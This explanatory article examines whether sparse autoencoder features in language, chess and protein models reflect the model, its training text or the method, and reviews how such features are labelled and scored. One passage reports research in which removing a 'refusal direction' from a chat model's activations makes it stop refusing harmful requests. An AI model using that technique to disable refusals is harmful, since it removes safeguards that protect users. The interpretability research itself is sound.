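# Whether sparsity priors and text data bias dictionary learning toward human-readable concepts

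## How sparse dictionaries are trained, labelled and scored

Dictionary learning methods split the internal activity of a neural network into many simpler parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, apply these methods mostly to language models. Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that they train on the first network's internal activity. People can often say in a few words what a part responds to, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. That readability might be a property of the model, or it might come from the method, because researchers choose the text, the training penalty and the language of the labels.

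### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its result. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the residual stream has 512 numbers per token. Each layer also contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block whose units are called the network's neurons.

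Interpreting neurons one at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) found a neuron in a one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation for such neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a unit that the model itself represents or uses. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, and a network can give each feature one of those. Features that are active together then interfere with each other slightly. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) explains that superposition is useful only if each feature is rarely active, so that few features interfere on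 any one token.

If this is right, a method that returns at most 512 directions, as principal component analysis does, cannot find all the features. The dictionary has to be overcomplete, with more entries than the activation has dimensions. But an activation can then be written as a sum of dictionary entries in infinitely many ways, and Bricken and colleagues note that the problem is solvable only if we assume that few entries are active at once. This assumption, called the sparsity prior, selects one of the possible sums. It rests on hypotheses that may fail. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point to models that represent some things in ways other than as directions, and they consider sparsity a poor proxy for interpretability when it is optimised too strongly.

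### The SAE objective, with one activation worked through

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$, in the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a learned offset and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU). Each number in $z$ is the strength of one latent, meaning one dictionary entry with its direction and its activation on each token. Many papers call these entries features. The word latent leaves it open whether the entry matches anything the model uses. The decoder then scales each latent's direction by its strength and adds them up to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction. Training minimises

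$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of $z$, the sum of the absolute latent activations, weighted by $\lambda$. Researchers want a small L0, the number of active latents, but L0 changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. They therefore penalize L1 instead.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary has three latents with directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which people have named "French", "legal text" and "French legal text". The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and $b_{\text{pre}} = 0$. The dot products of $x$ with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5. If the learned offsets are −3, −4 and −0.5, the ReLU outputs $z = (0, 0, 4.5)$ and the decoder returns $(2.7, 3.6)$. The squared error is 0.25 and the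 L1 term with $\lambda = 1$ is 4.5, so the loss is 4.75.

The same dictionary can also reconstruct this activation perfectly in infinitely many ways, but all of them have a higher loss. The lowest loss among them is 5, from setting "French legal text" to 5 and the other two latents to zero. Setting "French" to 3 and "legal text" to 4 gives a loss of 7, and blends of these two solutions fall in between. The penalty therefore gives the single combined latent a lower loss than the pair, and also pulls that latent's strength below its true value. The activation alone doesn't determine which of the two descriptions is right.

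Gao and colleagues object to L1 because it causes this shrinkage and only approximates L0. They instead use TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. With $k = 1$, the products 3, 4 and 5 become $(0, 0, 5)$, and the reconstruction is exact. A variant called BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ latents per token over a batch, so some tokens get more than others. TopK removes the shrinkage but still imposes a sparsity prior, by limiting the number of active latents instead of penalizing their activations.

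A dictionary can have low error and high sparsity without being meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents and $k = 1$ could assign a latent to every point in the space and reconstruct everything perfectly, without capturing any structure. Real dictionaries are far from this extreme, and their reconstructions also lose some information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

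### From activating texts to an English label

Training produces directions and strengths but no labels. Researchers used to label each latent by reading the texts on which it is active, but for dictionaries with millions of entries they now use a language model. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and list their strengths. A second model, Llama 3.1 70B, then reads the snippets. It is instructed to describe briefly what they have in common and not to list alternatives, so every latent gets one English phrase, whether or not one phrase fits it.

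The choice of snippets changes the label. For one latent, the most strongly activating texts gave a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. Snippets from the whole range of activation strengths gave a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and it predicted the latent's behaviour much better (0.93 against 0.74 on the detection test described below). For another latent, the strongest examples worked better, giving a clear label about food and leftovers, while the full range gave a muddled one about prepositions and possession.

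Some recent work changes how features are labelled. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent propose competing labels and test them on prompts written for that purpose. This produced better labels than generating them in a single pass. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions in a small structured language instead of free English. These descriptions were equally accurate, shorter and more consistent.

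### Scoring the label

An auto-interpretation score measures how well a label predicts where its latent is active. The oldest version is **simulation**, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023 for neurons. A judge, usually a language model, sees the label and a text and predicts the latent's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths, so an uninformative label scores about 0 and a perfect one 1. Cunningham and colleagues published labels and scores for the first five latents of one dictionary, without selecting them:

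| Label written by GPT-4 | Simulation score |
|---|---|
| parts of individual names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with "w" | 0.55 |
| the number "5", with weaker activity on names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| legal terms and court case references | 0.19 |

All five labels read smoothly, including the one that predicts nothing. A high score can also mislead. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" is far too broad for this unit but scores well, because the test texts contain few other uses of "stop".

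**Detection** and **fuzzing** use yes-or-no answers instead. In detection, the judge reads the label and decides whether the latent is active anywhere in each snippet. If the label is about American football positions, the judge should say yes to a snippet about a Patriots tight end and no to one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each snippet are marked, and the judge decides whether the right ones are marked. With equal numbers of yes and no cases, guessing scores 0.5 on either test. Paulo and colleagues measured a median score of 0.51 for labels assigned to latents at random and about 0.75 for the proper labels. A quarter of the proper labels scored below 0.67 on fuzzing.

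The two tests can give the same label very different scores. One latent in their sample was active on phrases such as "is needed" and "is technically correct". Its label, about linking verbs, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The label described the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the latent responds to it.

**Intruder detection** scores a latent without using a label. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) show a judge five snippets, four that activate the latent to a similar degree and one that does not, and ask for the odd one out. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The two researchers judged 56 latents themselves and averaged 65%, rising to 78% where the latent was most strongly active. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with theirs. Paulo and Belrose omit the label because a person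 may grasp what four texts share without being able to put it briefly. Their standard is therefore looser than the strict sense of human-readable, which requires a short phrase that predicts when the unit is active.

Beating chance is also a weak requirement. Intruder detection works on models that never see text, and *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of proteins and other biological molecules. The judge beat the 20% guessing rate by a statistically significant margin on 61 of 141 latents, but the paper counts a latent as interpretable only when the judge is right at least half the time.

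### What the first papers found readable

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and compared the latents with neurons, random directions and the output of older decomposition methods. In the early layers the SAE latents had clearly higher simulation scores. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the final layer. Some latents were very narrow, such as one that was active on apostrophes and others that were active on apostrophes in particular contractions.

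Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activations to split the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model into 4,096 latents. They studied latents for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. A team member also rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

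In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Their best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although they trained the dictionary only on text.

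Enthusiasm for SAEs has since cooled. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review large evaluations in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a concept chosen in advance or steering a model towards it. They argue that SAEs are still good for discovering concepts nobody specified. That use depends heavily on the features being as readable as they seem, because a researcher who does not know what to expect has little else to check a discovery against.

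### Where the readability could come from

Bricken and colleagues asked in 2023 whether latents reflect the model or the data. An activation depends on both the input text and what the model does to it. Latents could also reflect the procedures described above, namely sampling one token at a time, the sparsity prior and the labelling. Changing one of these factors while keeping the others fixed can separate their effects, at least roughly.

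If readable latents come from the trained model, a dictionary trained on the same text but on a network with random weights should contain far fewer of them. If they come from the text, they should still appear when the weights are random, and they should change when the text changes. Token-by-token sampling could also favour units that switch on for a single word, because the SAE receives each activation without its neighbours. If so, training on longer stretches of text should produce units that change more slowly and stay active longer, even in the same model.

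If the sparsity prior makes the latents readable, replacing it with another constraint should give different latents that reconstruct the activations about as well but are harder to name. If the labelling is responsible, a new judge or a stricter test will change which latents count as readable, even though the dictionary stays the same. More than one of these explanations is probably true to some extent.

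A latent that passes every readability test may still not be something the model uses in its computation. A post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain the activations' statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model's own computation uses. For instance, if French legal texts are common in the data, a "French legal text" latent compresses the activations well and is a feature of the activations. But it is not a feature of the model if every later layer uses "French" and "legal text" separately. One of the post's writers agreed in the discussion under it that this is not a conclusive argument against the whole approach.

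A natural reply is to test how a latent affects the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script. Since SAE training doesn't use information about how later layers use an activation, they take such effects as evidence about the model and not just the data. The effects are good evidence that the direction matters to the model, but weaker evidence that it is a single unit. In the worked example, the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is a mixture of "French" and "legal text", so strengthening it would push the model towards French legal prose even if the model had no single unit for that combination.

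## How much of the readability comes from human text

Dictionary learning on a language model uses two text corpora. The first trains the model. Researchers then run the second through the trained model and fit the dictionary to the resulting activations. Both corpora usually consist of web pages, books and code that people wrote, so their effects are easy to confuse. The model can learn human concepts from its training corpus, but the dictionary's corpus can produce readable latents even for an untrained network.

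### A dictionary for a network without knowledge

In a toy example, the "network" is a lookup table that assigns each of 1,000 words a fixed random vector of 100 numbers, scaled to length 1. Whenever "river" occurs in a text, the activation is the vector for "river". Random 100-dimensional vectors are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two of them is typically about 0.1 in absolute value and rarely above 0.4, while the dot product of a vector with itself is 1.

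A TopK dictionary with 1,000 latents and $k = 1$ can reach zero error by having one latent for each word, pointing along that word's vector. When "river" occurs, the "river" latent gets a product of 1 and the others get much less, so TopK keeps the right latent and the reconstruction is exact. A labelling model given 40 snippets in which this latent is active only on "river" labels it "the word river", and the label passes every scoring test. All 1,000 latents are perfectly readable, although the lookup table contains no information about rivers or anything else.

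With only 500 latents, the dictionary can't cover every word. Leaving a word out adds error in proportion to how often the word occurs, so the best dictionary covers roughly the 500 most frequent words. Which words get a latent therefore depends on their frequency in the dictionary's training corpus, even though the lookup table treats all words alike.

The lookup table example mostly casts doubt on latents for single words. A lookup table would not yield a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, because the words for it in those languages have unrelated vectors. Only a network that has learned to connect those words could produce such a latent.

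### Structure in the data that the model does not use

The Apollo Research post raises a more general version of this problem, which applies to every method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation. It roughly defines features of the activations as the units that describe a layer's activations in the fewest bits, and features of the model as the units that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few connections between units in different layers. The post describes four ways the two can differ.

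Most important here, data can have structure that the model doesn't use. For example, a small model might compute some function of two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Every pair in the data might lie on a complicated curve, even though the model doesn't use the relationship between $x$ and $y$. Its activations would still lie on a transformed copy of the curve, and a researcher may mistake the curve for something the model has learned. Human text contains far more regularities than a finite model can use. Many of the unused ones will remain in the activations, because activations are transformed inputs.

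The other three problems could arise with any data. One is that a dictionary can have the wrong resolution. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, and an SAE with 500 latents covers it in 500 short segments. The model might instead use 100 directions, which are coarser over most of the curve and finer where later layers need precision. A researcher can't tell from the activations which set is right. SAEs on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer do produce such segments for a token's position in the text.

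Dictionaries can also miss compositional structure, as with the "French legal text" latent. In the post's example, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles. An SAE with four latents learns the four combinations, even if later layers read colour and shape separately. One of the post's writers added in the comments that sparsity does not always favour combinations. If ten features of one kind and ten of another were active together, a dictionary of combinations would need 100 active latents, while a dictionary of separate features would need only 20. In either case, the model may not use the sparser set of features.

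The last problem is that an SAE may find by-products of a computation instead of its result. Suppose an MLP uses ten neurons to approximate $x^2$. Each neuron computes a bent line, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax + b)$, and the output weights add the ten results together. The output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space, but an SAE trained on these neurons will probably return several directions, none of which is the one for $x^2$. A large MLP could run tens of thousands of such computations on overlapping sets of neurons. Their by-products would be active on related inputs, so they could look fairly interpretable to someone reading their top examples.

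One commenter noted that in the ten-neuron case it is easy to find the right direction from gradients, because the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is always a multiple of the output weights. This works, but it uses information about what happens after the layer, as the post recommends.

Another commenter accepted the examples but disputed how much they matter. A researcher who knows that a model represents red squares and red circles can add up their effects on later layers to get the effect of red. On this view, the model doesn't work in human concepts at all, and researchers are translating, so a slightly different set of units is still a good translation. One of the post's writers replied that the same argument would also justify using neurons, since they describe the activations without error and every feature of the model is some combination of them. If later analysis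 only needs to be able to recover the right units, an SAE is unnecessary. The commenter answered that latents have the advantage of being readable. That is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool, but making it means giving up the claim that their readability shows which units the model uses.

Others suggested testing whether a latent affects the output. As with the Arabic latent, this test can show that a direction affects the output, but not that it is a single unit.

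A further-reaching argument, from an earlier online discussion of SAEs, is that sparse latents are the wrong kind of thing to look for. Its example is a model that draws animals on request. The first half of the model turns the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the second half draws whatever the numbers specify. An SAE on the second half would probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one might find "fat giraffe". But the second half has no unit for giraffes, and it would draw a unicorn if given suitable numbers, even if the training data contained none. On this argument, sparse latents list the things that occur in the world, while the concepts of a mind or a model are more like the fifty numbers, a compact set of variables for encoding those things, with many in use at once.

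A language model does many different jobs, but only about one at a time. A single code for everything would need variables for the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the state of a piece of Rust code, and almost all of them would be irrelevant to any given text. Variables can therefore be active often within one job and still be sparse across all text. An SAE with limited room may then do better to use 50 latents for variables that describe animals than 1,000 for separate animals, because it also has to cover Latin and Rust. This argument depends on the dictionary being small relative to the number of jobs, so it is weaker for dictionaries with millions of latents, which may have room for concepts as specific as a fat giraffe.

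Language models may have less unused structure than the curve example, because predicting the next token rewards a model for learning almost any regularity in text. Most regularities a dictionary could find may therefore be ones the model has learned. A network with random weights helps to check this, because it has learned none of them.

### Trained and random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream with $k = 32$, using 100 million tokens of text and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The score is the probability that the judge ranks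 a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

The study compared five versions of each network. The embeddings in the table are the vectors a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

| Version | What differs from the trained model | Fuzzing score in Pythia-6.9B | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | nothing | well above chance | rises with depth |
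| Re-randomised, including embeddings | all weights are random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | similar to trained | low at all depths |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | the same, but with the trained embeddings | similar to trained | low at all depths |
| Step-0 | the weights are those from before training | similar to trained | low at all depths |
| Control | each occurrence of a token gets a new random embedding | near chance | high at all depths |

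The SAEs also reconstructed the random versions' activations about as well as the trained model's. The results held when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents and $k$ on Pythia-160M, and in a smaller set of experiments with a billion tokens.

The control's result fits the lookup-table example well. The control keeps the trained weights but removes the fixed link between a token and its vector, and the labels then predict almost nothing. A network with random weights keeps that link because each token always has the same input vector.

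The measure that did separate the networks was token entropy. For each latent, the researchers took the examples that activate it most and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that falls on each distinct token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that is active only on "river" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rises from layer to layer, so later latents respond to a wider range of tokens. In the random models it stays low, so their latents mostly respond to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues treat entropy as a rough sign of abstractness rather than a measure of it. The control's latents, for example, have high entropy but no meaning.

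They offer two explanations for why SAEs work so well on random networks. One is that the input is already in superposition and the network preserves it. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has only a few large entries, $D$ contains a direction for each entry and $\varepsilon$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon ,$$

which has the same sparse $z$ with new directions. A dictionary can find those directions whether or not $W$ is the result of training.

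The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. To test this, the researchers trained SAEs on artificial sparse data and on Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. The sparse data was much easier to reconstruct with few latents than the noise. This difference nearly disappeared after both passed through a random two-layer MLP, so the MLP had made even the noise look fairly sparse. GloVe word vectors, which are learned from text, differed less from noise than the artificial data did, and they too became easier to reconstruct after the random MLP.

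Heap and colleagues leave open whether the network mainly preserves sparse structure from the text or creates its own. If it preserves structure from the text, the latents are readable because words are readable. If it creates the structure, a label has nothing in the text to refer to unless that structure also lines up with words. Structure created by the network might therefore explain the good reconstructions, but the good labels probably also depend on structure preserved from the text.

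Earlier results look better for SAEs. Bricken and colleagues found that auto-interpretation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. In an informal experiment on the MLPs of Pythia-70M, most latents of the randomised model were active on more than 10% of tokens and showed no pattern. The best latents responded to a single token such as "man". When the experimenters kept the trained embeddings, the best latents responded to related tokens such as "make", "makes" and "making".

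Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of their small models, with the gap narrowing as the models grew. They suggest that larger SAEs have more specific latents, which are easier to label. The dictionary sizes are consistent with this explanation. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. At 64 latents per dimension, the dictionary for Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents, too few for one per token, while the dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has about 262,000. Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary had only 4,096. Where researchers collect activations may also matter. The residual stream is a sum that still includes each token's embedding as a term, whereas the output of an MLP's neurons does not contain it directly. Nobody seems to have varied dictionary size and collection site separately, so the disagreement could come from either.

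Heap and colleagues' experiment undermines the inference that a high average score shows an SAE has found concepts the model learned. A dictionary full of single-word latents also gets a high average, and trained models also yield many latents for single tokens or short phrases. The experiment covers one family of models and one labelling model, and Heap and colleagues do not deny that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones.

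### Changing the text that the dictionary sees

Researchers can also keep the model fixed and change only the corpus used to train the dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens. One used the Pile, a large collection that includes web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots.

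They tested whether each dictionary could describe the refusal direction, which is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Removing this direction makes the model stop refusing, so this is a rare case where researchers know beforehand that a direction matters to the model. One latent from the chat dictionary reconstructed the direction better than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. The chat dictionary's two most important latents for the task were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. In the Pile dictionary, one of the top latents was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The Pile latent closest to the refusal direction was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they occurred.

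When Kissane and colleagues removed the best chat latent's direction from the model, it refused harmful requests slightly less often than when they removed the refusal direction itself. Removing the best Pile latent's direction was less effective at suppressing refusals. They argue this is because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile while text about harmful things is common, so a dictionary of limited size has no latent for harmful instructions. The 500-latent dictionary in the lookup-table example leaves out rare words for the same reason.

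The corpus mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile, even though the base model had no chat training. This suggests the useful latent partly represents a kind of request, which a model can represent without tending to refuse it. The evidence comes from one small model and one SAE per corpus, so some of the differences could be due to chance in training.

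Researchers can compute the refusal direction without an SAE, so it is not an artifact of the chat corpus. But the corpus determined whether the dictionary had a latent for it. A researcher who had only the Pile dictionary would have seen plausible, readable latents about harm and had no sign that a cleaner one was missing.

Perhaps the best corpus is one the model writes itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that unfamiliar text produces latents that don't reflect the model. They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, let it generate about 100 million tokens in most cases, and trained TopK SAEs on the result. To measure stability, they trained each SAE twice from different random starting points, paired the latents of the two dictionaries, and calculated the share of pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

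The results were mixed. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of latents recurred with the model's own text, compared with 22% for two sets of instructions and answers and 13% for a third. For Pythia-1.4B, the share was about 71% with its own text and with two of the three instruction sets, so the choice made little difference. Ordinary web text did at least as well as self-generated text in most comparisons, and the share was higher with the Pile than with self-generated text for all five models that Cho and colleagues tested. They suggest that web text is diverse enough to cover what the models know, while their generated text was too narrow.

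Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", latents that are active on more than 10% of random token sequences. Self-generated text produced fewer of these in five of seven models. But the researchers did not check whether individual latents were readable, so we can't tell from the study whether the labels would change. Using a self-generated corpus also doesn't remove human text from the procedure, because a model that learned from human writing produces text much like it. The comparison is therefore between familiar and unfamiliar text.

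*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on 5 million tokens recovers much of the behaviour of one trained on 500 million, as measured by reconstruction and several other tests. But the two SAEs may not learn the same latents. In Cho and colleagues' experiments on LLaMA 3.1 8B, SAEs trained from two different starting points shared only about a tenth of their latents on each of the three corpora. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a model's activations equally well, and perhaps be equally readable, while splitting them into largely different parts.

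### Networks that learned from games

A different kind of test uses models trained without ordinary text. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small networks that predict the next move in chess and in Othello, a game in which players capture discs on an 8×8 board. The chess network learned from 16 million human games and the Othello network from 20 million games of random legal moves. Both receive only lists of moves, so they have to infer where the pieces are to predict legal moves reliably.

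The rules of a game supply a list of things a good dictionary might contain, such as "there is a white knight on f3". For chess, 12 kinds of piece on 64 squares make 768 such properties. The researchers defined the coverage of a dictionary as

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_{t}\,\max_{i}\, F_1(f_i, t;\, g) .$$

For each property $g$ in the list $G$, they look for the latent $f_i$ and activation threshold $t$ that predict it with the highest $F_1$ score. This score combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the property's instances that it detects. A second measure, board reconstruction, uses only latents whose activations correctly indicate some property at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games. It then tests how well those latents together recover the board in 1,000 other games. They also train linear probes, which are simple classifiers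 that learn from labelled examples to predict a given property from the model's activations.

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Training makes a very large difference for chess models. Heap and colleagues think their own result, for language models, differs because the sparse structure of text lines up with its meaning. An unusual word like "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, need not be rare.

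The choice of test probably matters too. A latent for the move "e4" would do well on fuzzing but poorly on coverage, because it carries little information about the board. Karvonen and colleagues mention that many of their latents did reflect surface properties such as particular tokens. If they had scored labels instead of board positions, the random networks might have done much better. Conversely, a language-model test of something the model must compute, and that no single token reveals, might clearly separate trained from random models.

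The board tests also have weaknesses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the same chess study found a reconstruction score of 0.52 at the first layer, where probes detect little information about the board. That score counts pieces still on their starting squares, which a method can often guess without tracking the game. The survey found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks it reviewed. And because the researchers choose the list of properties, a dictionary gets no credit for a unit that represents a property they left out.

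The networks' one departure from the obvious list was that readable latents usually described the board relative to the player about to move, as in "my king" rather than "the white king". People can easily name these concepts once they know to look for them. A score based on "white" and "black" would have missed many of them, and the researchers avoided this problem by only using activations from just before White's moves.

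### Proteins and the limits of expert labels

Proteins are a harder case than board positions, which have names because people wrote the rules. Evolution produced proteins, and biologists have described only part of what they do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs with 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of one such model, ESM-2-8M. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert annotations such as binding sites and structural motifs.

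In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched some concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. The scoring is lenient towards narrow latents, because Simon and Zou count an annotated region as detected if the latent is active anywhere in it. One latent is active on two positions in a family of enzymes whose annotated region is hundreds of amino acids long. It covers 1.1% of the annotated positions but is counted as detecting every region.

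When the protein model's weights were shuffled and the whole procedure was repeated, no latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept, but hundreds each responded to a single amino acid. Heap and colleagues found a similar pattern in language, where a random network yields latents for individual input symbols and more complex latents appear only after training. In English, a latent for a single symbol can have an interesting label such as "river", while in a protein its label can only be the name of an amino acid, such as "glycine". Human text makes the random network look better than it is because single words already carry so much meaning.

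Fewer than 20% of the protein latents that Simon and Zou found match a concept in Swiss-Prot, an expert-labeled database. The rest could be meaningless, or meaningful but missing from the database. To find out, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activate a latent to different degrees and had it write a description. Claude then used the description to predict the latent's activation on other proteins. Across 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and measured activation was 0.72. The descriptions predicted activation about equally well whether or not the latent matched a Swiss-Prot concept.

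Readability in this model extends well beyond the existing labels, but human knowledge still contributed to it, because Claude had Swiss-Prot's information about each protein when writing the descriptions and when making the predictions. A pattern that matches none of the categories biologists record would be hard to describe this way. One of the latents with a less accurate description responds to a particular helical shape that has no Swiss-Prot label and occurs in proteins with quite different functions.

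In some cases, the latents helped reveal annotations missing from the Swiss-Prot database. For example, one latent marks a single position in a known motif called the Nudix box. It was strongly active on a protein for which Swiss-Prot lists no such motif, but another database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif is there.

A richer vocabulary can make many more latents describable. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) used the same protein model and described the shape of the chain around each amino acid with 44 numbers, including its curvature, its twist and the mix of amino acids nearby. They trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where each latent is active. In the last layer, local geometry had a statistically significant association with 94% of latents, compared with 68% for InterPro's labels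 for individual positions. In the second layer, the figures were 84% and 42%.

These percentages overstate how much anyone understands. As Setlur and colleagues point out, significance only means that a prediction beats shuffled data. A latent is active on about 1% of positions, so the shuffled baseline is very low and even a weak predictor can beat it. Many of these latents are also predictable without being human-readable in the strict sense, because the prediction comes from a classifier over 44 numbers, not a short phrase. Still, coverage of the same latents rose from 42% to 84% when only the researchers' vocabulary changed, so low coverage doesn't necessarily mean that latents lack meaning.

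### Chess concepts without names

The clearest evidence of concepts outside the human vocabulary comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond to representations that emerged during its training. Overlap with human concepts therefore doesn't require human data. The structure of the task can be enough, at least in a game that people invented and have studied for centuries.

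Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for what lies outside the overlap. They did not train a dictionary. Instead they compared the line of play that AlphaZero prefers in a position with a worse line it had considered, and searched for a direction $v$ that separates the two:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for every step } t .$$

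Here $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the network's activations at step $t$ of the better and the worse line. The method needs no human labels, but it keeps a sparsity prior, which in this case favours directions that involve few neurons.

The researchers then kept a concept only if it contained information typical of AlphaZero's games and not of human ones, and if another AI agent could learn it from examples. Four leading grandmasters studied positions that illustrate the remaining concepts and chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one position, AlphaZero retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side of the board, whereas most players would use a rook to continue attacking the enemy king. Schut and colleagues describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces dynamically across the whole board, and say that any such label oversimplifies it.

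No short phrase predicts when a concept like this applies, so it fails the strict test of readability, but experts can still learn it from examples. An automatic labelling pipeline would give it a vague label or a low score, and researchers might discard it as noise. The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is ultimately not beyond human grasp. That conclusion is less general than it sounds, because the filter removed concepts that are hard to teach through examples before the grandmasters could see them.

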